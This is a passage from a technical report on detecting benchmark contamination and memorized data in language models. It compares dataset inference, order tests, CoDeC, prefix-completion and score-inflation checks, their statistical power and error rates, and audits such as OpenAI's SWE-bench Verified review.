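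Those high p-values are partly due to the method. The team repeated the test on ten random splits and combined the results with a formula that gives a low value only if all ten are low. Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999. This guards against false positives but somewhat reduces the test's power. The team also chose its way of handling extreme scores by comparing six options on the same data, and three of the five it rejected had produced false positives. An arbiter should therefore expect somewhat worse results on new data.

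The test's main assumption is that the suspect and validation sets are independent samples from the same source. Drafts may violate this assumption because they are less polished than finished text, and even a random split of one person's writing may not satisfy it. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not trained on, with other unused posts as the validation set. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. In one version, a classifier that used only the text could hardly distinguish the two sets (AUC 0.52), so a blind baseline would have given little warning.

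Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, and that the gap grew as they increased the number of passages taken from each post from 5 to 25. A t-test that treats passages from the same post as independent overstates the strength of the evidence, so chance differences among a few dozen topics can look like signs of training.

### Generating the comparison texts

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference*, replaces the validation set with machine-written text:

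1. Cut the suspect texts into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and set some aside.
2. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the rest.
3. Give the generator the beginning of each passage that was set aside and have it write an ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the validation set.
4. Train one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another using the text plus the audited model's membership scores.
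5. Test whether adding the scores makes the classifier more accurate.

The assumption is that the scores will help to tell real endings from generated ones only if the audited model trained on the real ones. But a language model's loss can help to spot machine-written text even without that training, because generated endings tend to be simpler than real ones and so have a lower loss. Training would instead lower the loss of the real endings, so Zhao and colleagues let the scores count only in that direction.

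On a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the method flagged the training portions of 16 parts of the Pile at p < 0.05 and none of the held-out portions. But four held-out portions had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for comparison texts by using the order of a benchmark's questions. A benchmark is usually a file that lists its questions in some arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and a model that did not should have no preference for the published order. With log-probability access, an auditor can check this in three steps:

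1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the questions many times, computing the log-probability each time.
3. Count how many shuffles have a higher log-probability than the published order, and calculate p = (count + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles beats the published order, p is 0.01. The guarantee has the same basis as the ranking test for canaries, except that an order is chosen at random instead of a string. It assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the benchmark's makers were equally likely to publish the questions in any order. That is certain only if they shuffled the file before releasing it.

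Very small p-values would take a great many shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a version that needs less computation. They split the benchmark into 50 blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle only within blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero.

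To measure the test's power, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. The version of the test that needs less compute gave p-values below one in ten billion for every test set that appeared at least ten times in the training data. It missed all three test sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. In a follow-up with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

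Existing benchmarks do not always meet the assumption. For 14 of MMLU's 57 test files, the test was positive for contamination in GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or in BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. A few of these results could be due to chance, but files with numbered questions or duplicates also have a natural order that any model can pick up.

Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, is borderline given that they ran about 30 tests. They infer from their planted test sets that the models had probably not trained on most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times. This estimate is more useful than reporting "no evidence", but it is based on one small model and may not hold for models trained on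 far more text.

The test can only detect a benchmark that the model processed in its published order. It fails if a developer shuffles the questions before fine-tuning on them, or if the model saw only a forum thread about a single question. Makers of new benchmarks can plant stronger evidence. *DyePack* adds special items with randomly chosen target answers, so an auditor can calculate the exact false-positive rate and needs only the model's answers.

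### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, a method that measures how seeing one item from a dataset affects a model's predictions of other items in it. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the example usually helps because it reveals the format and style. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what the model memorized. CoDeC computes the log-probability of each item alone and again with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose log-probability falls when the other item is added.

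Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model has not trained on score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for example because their items are too varied for one to help predict another. Across 13 models, the score separated training datasets from others with an AUC of 99.9%. But the two groups were not matched, because the other datasets were newer and often of a different kind, such as recent benchmarks and news.

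CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text rather than membership. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions they had left out. They accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Researchers nevertheless use the method to check their own results. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a reasoning technique, used CoDeC to audit all of its benchmarks for contamination.

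### How many items a test needs

Before running any of these tests, an auditor should know how much exposure it could detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work this out from three quantities:

- **m** is the number of benchmark items tested.
- **α** is the *exposed fraction*, the share of those items that the model trained on.
- **e** is the separability of exposed and unexposed items under the chosen attack. It equals the difference between their average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the unexposed scores.

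If exposure shifts the scores of only a fraction α of the benchmark's m items, by e standard deviations each, it shifts the average score by α · e standard deviations. The average varies by 1/√m standard deviations from sample to sample, so the shift is α · e · √m times as large as this variation.

For a false-positive rate of 5%, the detection threshold must be 1.645 units of that variation above the average expected without exposure. For 80% power, the true average must be about 0.84 units above the threshold. Setting α · e · √m equal to the total of 2.486 and solving for m gives:

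m ≈ (2.486 / (α · e))²

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to an e of about 0.29. The test then needs 76 items if the model trained on all of them and about 7,600 if it trained on a tenth of them, because dividing the exposed fraction by ten multiplies the required number of items by a hundred.

Few benchmarks are that large. OpenBookQA's test set has 500 questions, GSM8K's has 1,319 and BoolQ's file has 3,270. Turning the formula around gives the smallest exposed fraction that a test could detect with 80% power on each:

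| AUC of the attack on single items | OpenBookQA (500) | GSM8K (1,319) | BoolQ (3,270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.516 (plain loss, matched Wikipedia) | Not even 100% | Not even 100% | 77% |
| 0.58 | 39% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.88 (curated school maths) | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The top and bottom rows use AUCs from matched tests on Pythia and OLMo 2. An auditor could miss a model trained on all of GSM8K's test questions if the attack were as weak as the plain loss is on Wikipedia text. An attack as strong as those on curated maths would probably catch a leak of about 55 questions.

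These figures apply when the auditor already knows how unexposed items score. In practice the auditor has to estimate this from a comparison set, which adds variation. If the comparison set is the same size as the benchmark, the smallest detectable fraction for GSM8K at an AUC of 0.58 rises from 24% to 34%. If the comparison set has only 250 items, testing more benchmark items soon stops lowering the smallest detectable fraction.

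A better attack can increase e, but there is a limit. Shihab and colleagues prove that no test can have useful power when the product of three quantities is close to zero: the exposed fraction, the square root of m, and the true separability of the model's behaviour on exposed and unexposed items. If training leaves no trace that the auditor can detect with the access they have, the separability is zero, and so is the product for any number of items.

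The planning formula underestimated how many items were needed when Shihab and colleagues tried it on small samples. They trained six small models further on half of a collection of news or encyclopedia texts, which gave them 12 test cases with known members. In the nine cases that passed their validity checks, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for 80% power, but the actual power at those sizes was between 1% and 74%. The formula typically gave about 59% of the number needed, so the 76 items in the example above may need to be closer to 130.

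They suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down with so few items, but did not isolate the cause. Simulating the actual test on calibration data worked better. It gave sample sizes with 79% to 92% power in eight cases and returned none for the ninth, where the formula's sample size had given 1% power.

Separability also depends on how the benchmark got into the training data. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on up to 200 questions, with four copies of each. Exact copies produced an effect of about 1.0 standard deviations, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with scrambled word order 0.44. A test would therefore need about twice as many items to detect paraphrases as exact copies, and about five times as many to detect scrambled copies. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect, so a test that reliably detects copied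 questions may still miss a leaked answer key.

### How the tests performed on benchmarks

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They ran 335 evaluations in which they knew the right answer, and 201 of the results, or 60%, were correct. The counts below treat an inconclusive result as wrong:

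| Method | Random splits of the Pile | Benchmarks, OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not run | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

Even 60% overstates how well the tests work, because a test that cannot detect training is still right whenever the model did not train on the data. The OLMo 2 evaluations covered the training and test portions of three benchmarks, and the models had trained on only one of these six portions, the training portion of GSM8K. Answering "not trained" every time would have scored 15 out of 18, higher than either of the two methods that completed all 18 evaluations.

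LLM Dataset Inference worked well on the Pile, where a random split had made the two sets alike. It missed the web pages but had no false positives. For the OLMo 2 benchmarks, Zarzecki and colleagues compared each benchmark's training portion with its test portion. The method correctly flagged GSM8K in all three models, but it also flagged MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in all three, probably because the two portions of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the researchers judged them against OLMo 2's documented training data, which might not account for stray copies on web pages.

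The method also failed to detect MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models, though all of them had trained on it. It often missed the Polish models' fine-tuning data too, for which the researchers had only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples per set.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because benchmarks are too small to train a good generator. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the generated endings were so unnatural that a classifier could recognize them from the text alone, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Adding the membership scores barely improved the classification. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all the available text, the text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The method got 13 correct results on OLMo 2, but 12 of them were for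 MMLU and DROP, where there was nothing to detect.

CoDeC flagged every set from the Pile, both training and held-out, so it was right exactly half the time. It could distinguish broad kinds of data, giving pre-training sources higher scores on average than benchmarks used only for evaluation, but it could not identify which portion of a dataset a model had trained on. On OLMo 2, its scores fell as the models got larger, whether or not the models had trained on the data.

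### Invalid tests and underpowered tests

Shihab and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that evaluations often report together. A test is *invalid* if something other than training can produce a positive result, as when LLM Dataset Inference compares a benchmark's training questions with harder test questions. A test is *underpowered* if it is sound but has too few items, or too weak an attack, to detect the exposure that matters. An example is the order test on a benchmark that appeared once in the training data.

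Underpowered and invalid tests need different remedies. Adding items helps an underpowered test, but it makes an invalid one give wrong results with greater apparent confidence. To fix an invalid test, the auditor needs better comparison texts. The auditor can check for invalidity by running a blind baseline or by applying the test to a model that cannot have trained on the data, as Oren and colleagues did with BioMedLM.

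A method can be both underpowered and invalid. Zarzecki and colleagues call Post-Hoc Dataset Inference underpowered at benchmark scale, but it also flagged held-out posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, as training data for all four Pythia models. This suggests the method is invalid, and adding more of the same poorly generated text would not fix that.

A negative result alone does not show whether the model is clean or the test is weak. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a developer trained on some of GSM8K's test questions. The auditor runs a valid test on all 1,319 questions at a 5% false-positive rate, using an attack with an AUC of 0.58, and finds nothing. If the auditor suspected training on 24% of the questions, the test had 80% power, and the probability that the developer trained on them falls to 17%. If the auditor suspected training on only 5% of the questions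 (66 of them), the test had 13% power, and the probability falls only to 48%.

Zarzecki and colleagues applied LLM Dataset Inference to models whose training data is secret. It flagged the training portion of GSM8K in the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families but not in Google's Gemma 3, and they infer that Gemma 3 probably did not train on it. The method had detected the same data in all three OLMo 2 models, so it has some power. But they do not estimate its power on Gemma 3, and it had missed known training data in many other models. The negative result therefore makes it less likely that Gemma 3 trained on GSM8K, but by an unknown amount.

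Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that makers of medical tests must establish the smallest amount their test can detect. They want the same requirement for tests of whether a model reveals personal data. Draft European guidelines on anonymization call for such tests but don't say how to validate them. In their example, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is run on 1,000 training records. It will raise one false alarm on average even if the model reveals nothing, so two or three flags would prove little. Such a test could miss leaks that affect several people, so its report should state that limit along with the test's bias and uncertainty.

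For a benchmark audit, the equivalent statement would give the kind of exposure tested for, the smallest exposed fraction the test could detect, and the power at that fraction. Calculating the fraction and the power requires items that the model is known to have trained on and similar items that it did not train on. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an external auditor of a closed model generally has neither, and so cannot estimate e or the exposed fraction without further assumptions. The auditor can then make only a conditional claim, for example that the test would probably have detected an exposed fraction of 24% or more if the attack's AUC on this model were 0.58. For most leading commercial models, an auditor cannot make even that claim with the order test, CoDeC or either form of dataset inference, because these methods need the model's probabilities for text that the auditor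 supplies, which most of those models do not provide. DyePack does not need these probabilities, but it works only on benchmarks whose makers planted the special items before release.

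## Checking benchmarks for contamination

An outside auditor of a benchmark often has both the questions and the reference answers. Some checks, unlike the order test and dataset inference, need only the text a model writes. The auditor can try to get the model to reproduce the benchmark, or can ignore the training data and check whether the model does better on the benchmark than on similar questions.

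### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Each task comes from an *issue*, a bug report or request that programmers resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The human-written fix is called the *gold patch*. The issues and fixes are public, so a developer who trains a model on public code can easily collect them by accident.

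In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons, and the two are connected. A faulty test may require something that the issue never mentions, such as a function with a particular name, so a model that passes may have been trained on information about the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". This information could have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, but it would help the model pass either way.

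To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to make the other model reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the answer, and could adapt to earlier replies.
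3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained. It also labelled the reply's contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI chose to publish, one for each model.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. GPT-5 supplied only the ID, "django__django-11099", which contains the project's name and a number but no information about the issue or its fix. Gemini returned the issue's title almost word for word, along with a patch that made the right one-character correction in two places, at the right line numbers. Gemini must have trained on text that connected the number with the fix, but that text could have been a GitHub page rather than the benchmark itself.

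The Claude example is weaker. GPT-5's prompt to Claude said that the issue was about stopping an automatic conversion in Astropy, an astronomy library, and requested the relevant code and the comment above it. Claude reproduced both exactly. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they come from the old version of Astropy, which a model receives when it attempts the task. The reply shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's old code, but it is little evidence that Claude had memorized the fix.

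GPT-5.2's hint was part of the issue's title, which said that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model named the right function and added a check for a missing username or password. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but the model put the check before a step that looks up a missing username, and the gold patch puts it after. The hint contains most of the solution, so only the function's name and the password check had to come from somewhere else.

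The audit therefore supports the claim that some tasks were in the training data, with better published evidence for Gemini than for the other two. It does not establish how many, because OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model could reproduce. The number could be a handful or several hundred. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but not how many points this added to any score.

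The audit also doesn't give a false-positive rate. OpenAI could have estimated one by running the same 15 turns on tasks newer than the models. It could also have measured how much the questioner, GPT-5, leaks by giving it a plausible but false patch and counting how often the other model "remembered" it. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete gold patch. The judges evidently did not rate everything as contaminated, but the difference may partly reflect SWE-bench Pro's longer tasks, which are harder to recite.

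OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models show signs of remembering. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model one at a time, from the most general to the most specific. After each piece, they checked whether the model had produced correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model tested showed some evidence of memory on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

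The 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes work out from the issue. The 18% is better evidence of contamination, but some fixes are easy to guess once the problem is clear. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of successful patches on SWE-bench, which found that in about a third of cases the issue or its comments already contained the solution. In those cases, a model can match the gold patch just by reading the task.

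### Completing half a question

*Partial-prompt completion* gives the model only the first part of a benchmark question, with no instructions, and compares the model's ending with the real one. This avoids the problem of a questioner who knows the answer. The strict criterion is *exact match*. A looser one, *ROUGE-L*, measures the longest sequence of words that the two endings share in the same order, allowing gaps.

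Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied this test to Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even after training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues suspected that it had memorized the problems. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", one Qwen model supplied the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 invented a different question. The share of endings that matched exactly depended on how much of the problem the model received:

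| Model and problems | First 40% | First 60% | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the last two rows cover problems published after Qwen2.5. At a 60% prefix, the results differ greatly between models and between old and new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems from only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench.

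Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training experiment. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards had apparently helped Qwen2.5 recall memorized answers to MATH-500, so contamination had misled researchers about the training method as well as the model.

The last column of the table is less reassuring, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B "completed" a sixth of the AIME 2025 problems, which were published after the model. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested for such false positives with seven open-weight models and 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, treating all the problems as unseen. Exact match flagged 8.6% of the results when the prompt contained 80% of the problem, and none when it contained 40% or 60%. At 60%, the usual ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75 still flagged up to 6.7% of the problems for a single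 model.

The main reason is that short endings are easy to predict. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the model is shown the first 80%. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed the ROUGE-L threshold on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a question and leaving at least 15 words to complete.

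Sixty problems are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if a model produces no false positives, its true rate could be as high as about 5%. Pooling seven models gives 420 results, but they are not independent because every model received the same problems. Three of the models may also have trained on AIME 2025, and versions of several of its problems were online before the contest, so some flags could be correct. On AIME 2026, which is newer than every model tested, exact match at an 80% prefix still flagged 6.2%.

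These error rates do not undermine the main result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 60% of each problem, the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family exactly completed 1.2% to 3.0% of MATH-500 in Anand's test. Even if all of those matches were lucky guesses, guessing would explain only a few percentage points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6%.

Anand also used models from other families as reference models to estimate how predictable each ending was. A problem counted as memorized only if the model's ending was close to the real one while the typical ending from the reference models was not. By this test, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems counted as memorized for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a 60% prefix, compared with at most 1.6% for the models outside its family. As usual with reference models, there is a risk that they trained on the benchmark too.

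### Contamination that later training hides

Contamination can raise a model's score even if the model fails to complete any questions. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with further training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, but Anand found only 2.6% for the distilled version. The further training may have erased the model's memory of the problems, or it may have stopped the model from reciting them without removing their benefit to its score. Anand regards the result as consistent with a missed detection but not as proof of one.

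In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and then tried to distinguish those questions from the other half. At first, the plain loss attack had an average AUC of about 0.75. This fell to about 0.61 after a short stage of reinforcement learning on other problems, and kept falling as that stage continued. The contaminated models still kept an average advantage of about 7 percentage points on the benchmarks.

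In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Almost every detection method then performed near chance, even though one model's average score rose from 48% to 60%. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not trained on, so the trained and untrained questions looked alike. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so individual AUCs are noisy, but the signal weakened across most methods and benchmarks.

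Leading models now undergo extensive reinforcement learning, so an auditor who finds no trace of a benchmark in one of them learns little about whether the developer trained on that benchmark.

### Looking for an inflated score

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high compared with the model's performance on similar questions, whatever the cause. Their test needs only the model's answers:

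1. Choose a *reference benchmark* that tests the same skill as the original.
2. Run a set of other models on both benchmarks, and fit a curve H that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original.
3. Run the suspect model on both, and calculate the excess:

δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference)

4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the other models, to find out how easily chance could produce such an excess.

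In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models at that level would get about 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder, but this one gets 72%, an excess of 35 percentage points. Comparing 72% with 60% directly would give an excess of only 12 points because it ignores the difference in difficulty.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what kinds of inflation the test can find. The auditor can reword the original questions, write new ones of the same kind, or use a different benchmark for the same skill. Rewording keeps the difficulty almost the same but misses any gain that carries over to the reworded questions. A different benchmark can detect broader inflation, but scores on it may differ for unrelated reasons. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K compared with another maths benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues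 think the answer format was probably responsible, because GSM8K lets a model write out its working and the other benchmark requires it to choose an answer immediately.

The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 deliberately contaminated models. Using new questions of the same kind, the method detected 98.4% of them, compared with 70.5% for the best membership-based method, and its estimates of score inflation closely followed the true values. Among existing models, Mistral 7B's score of 39% on GSM8K was about 8 points higher than expected, and Llama 3 70B had a similar excess on a science benchmark. None of the 20 models in the paper's reference set did significantly worse when the questions were merely reworded.

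ConStat measures inflation only relative to other models, so if all of them have trained on the benchmark, it will miss the inflation they share. A positive result also does not show what a developer did. Three models at the top of a public leaderboard had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K, which Dekoninck and colleagues suggest could result from people picking the best scorers out of thousands of candidates. A buyer should distrust the score whatever the cause, but a regulator could not conclude from the excess that anyone had trained on the benchmark.

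Several teams have made similar comparisons without ConStat's statistics. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 8% when researchers faithfully recreated GSM8K with new questions. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue's text and the project's name, and asked which file needed fixing. Models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only up to 53% of the time on issues from other popular Python projects. The gap remained when the researchers left out issues that mentioned a file path.

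Memory of the benchmark could explain this gap, but so could better general knowledge of the 12 SWE-bench projects. The issues in SWE-bench Verified may also be clearer, because OpenAI's reviewers had removed badly described tasks. In another test, Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. The output exactly matched at least one changed passage in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of those passages may be short enough to guess, as with the short endings of maths problems. The researchers also did not run this test on unseen tasks.

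Chen and colleagues used a tighter comparison, keeping the tasks but disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. For the reordered and rewritten code, they ran the benchmark's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. Together, these changes lowered success rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

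Unfamiliar names could make any code harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks newer than the models. Success rates on these tasks did not fall, although the models needed more steps. This suggests that familiarity accounts for much of the drop on the older tasks. But a model can be familiar with a project's layout without having seen the fix, so the drop of 6.0 to 14.4 points does not measure how much the models gained from memorized solutions.

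### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers have to control a model's exposure to a benchmark to connect that exposure with its scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with written solutions. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about the same as those trained with none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

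But even one copy noticeably lowered the loss on the test problems. For most of the models, the loss fell below the lowest value that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated any amount of clean training could reach. A test based on loss might therefore correctly detect a leak that had no effect on the score. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, a higher score with little trace of the leak left to detect, so an auditor can't use the strength of a detection to estimate how much a score is inflated.

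Training on more fresh data after the exposure diluted the effect. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination, because one unlikely word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution. An auditor could look for such a drop by running a benchmark at two temperatures, but users can no longer change the temperature of some leading models.

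The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They take this as evidence that the models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. But their largest model had only 344 million parameters, and even the clean models solved almost none of the problems. Larger models might be able to transfer what they memorize, even if models this small cannot.

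*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found such transfer in models with 7 and 31 billion parameters. Singh used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Two copies of each model were fine-tuned, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

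The gain was almost the same on reworded tasks. The largest gain was 10.7 points with the original wording and 10.3 with the new wording. A test that compared the two scores would have found an inflation of 0.4 points, when the true figure was over 10. These effect sizes don't carry over to real benchmarks, because the training data repeated each answer many times and reasoning could not help. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a rewording test and still have a badly inflated score.

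### What an auditor can report

| Check | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model about a task | It trained on text containing the details it gave, if the hints did not supply them | Very little, since other questions might have worked |
| Completing questions from a prefix of 60% or less | It trained on the text of many of these questions, if it rarely completes unseen ones and other models rarely complete these | It does not readily recite the questions |
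| Comparing scores on original and reworded questions | Its score depends on the original wording | Little about inflation, which can survive rewording |
| Comparing scores on original and new questions of the same kind | Its score is too high relative to the comparison models, for whatever reason | Any excess over those models is probably smaller than the test could detect |

For the first two checks, the auditor should publish the prompts, the number of items tried, and the successes. On the published evidence, an auditor could report that Gemini 3 Flash Preview had been trained on the fix for at least one SWE-bench Verified task, but not that its score was too high by a specific amount.

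Some evaluators go further and recalculate scores without the suspicious items. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this for three SWE-bench sets when it released Claude Opus 4.7. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimization problems from published papers, asked models to describe each paper's problem and method from its title alone. It then removed every task that any model seemed to recognize, which left 74 of 180. The leading models stayed the same, so the top rankings probably did not depend on the flagged tasks.

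A score recalculated without the flagged tasks is hard to interpret, because flagged and unflagged tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%, and an auditor flags 90 tasks, of which the model solves 85. Without those 90, its score is 315 out of 410, or 76.8%. The drop of 3.2 points is not an estimate of inflation, because it may be too large if well-known tasks are easier, or too small if some of the remaining 410 were also in the training data. The auditor can report both scores and the rule for flagging tasks, and say whether the ranking changed.

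None of these checks lets an outsider certify that a developer kept a benchmark out of the training data. A buyer can rely more on scores from questions written after the model was finished, or from private questions that the developer has never had. Even then, a model with internet access may look up the answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) blocks such retrieval but acknowledges that memorization remains possible, because its public tasks and their fixes are older than the models it evaluates.

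## Checking for memorized secrets and private text

Membership inference addresses only whether a text, such as a password, medical record or private letter, was in a model's training data. Someone whose private text may have been included could also ask whether the model stores it and whether a user can get the model to output it.

A model has *memorized* a text if training encoded that particular text in its weights in some form. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model can't reproduce a text it hasn't memorized, but it may have memorized texts that no practical prompt will make it output.

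For most privacy audits, whether a model stores and can output private text matters more than membership, meaning whether the text was in its training data. If training left no usable trace of a patient's notes, the model can't reveal them, even if the developer collected them. If the model does store them, they could come out later, for example after further training or after someone publishes the weights. Membership matters most when the complaint is about the collection itself, such as when a hospital shares records without consent.

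### Ruling out a lucky guess

Getting a model to output a secret shows that the model can reveal it, but an auditor also has to rule out coincidence before concluding that the secret came from the training data.

If the secret is an access key of 20 characters, each drawn at random from the 62 letters and digits, there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible keys. A model that never trained on this key can produce it only by chance, with an average probability of about 1 in 7 × 10³⁵ per attempt. Even after a million attempts, the chance of a coincidental match is about 1 in 7 × 10²⁹.

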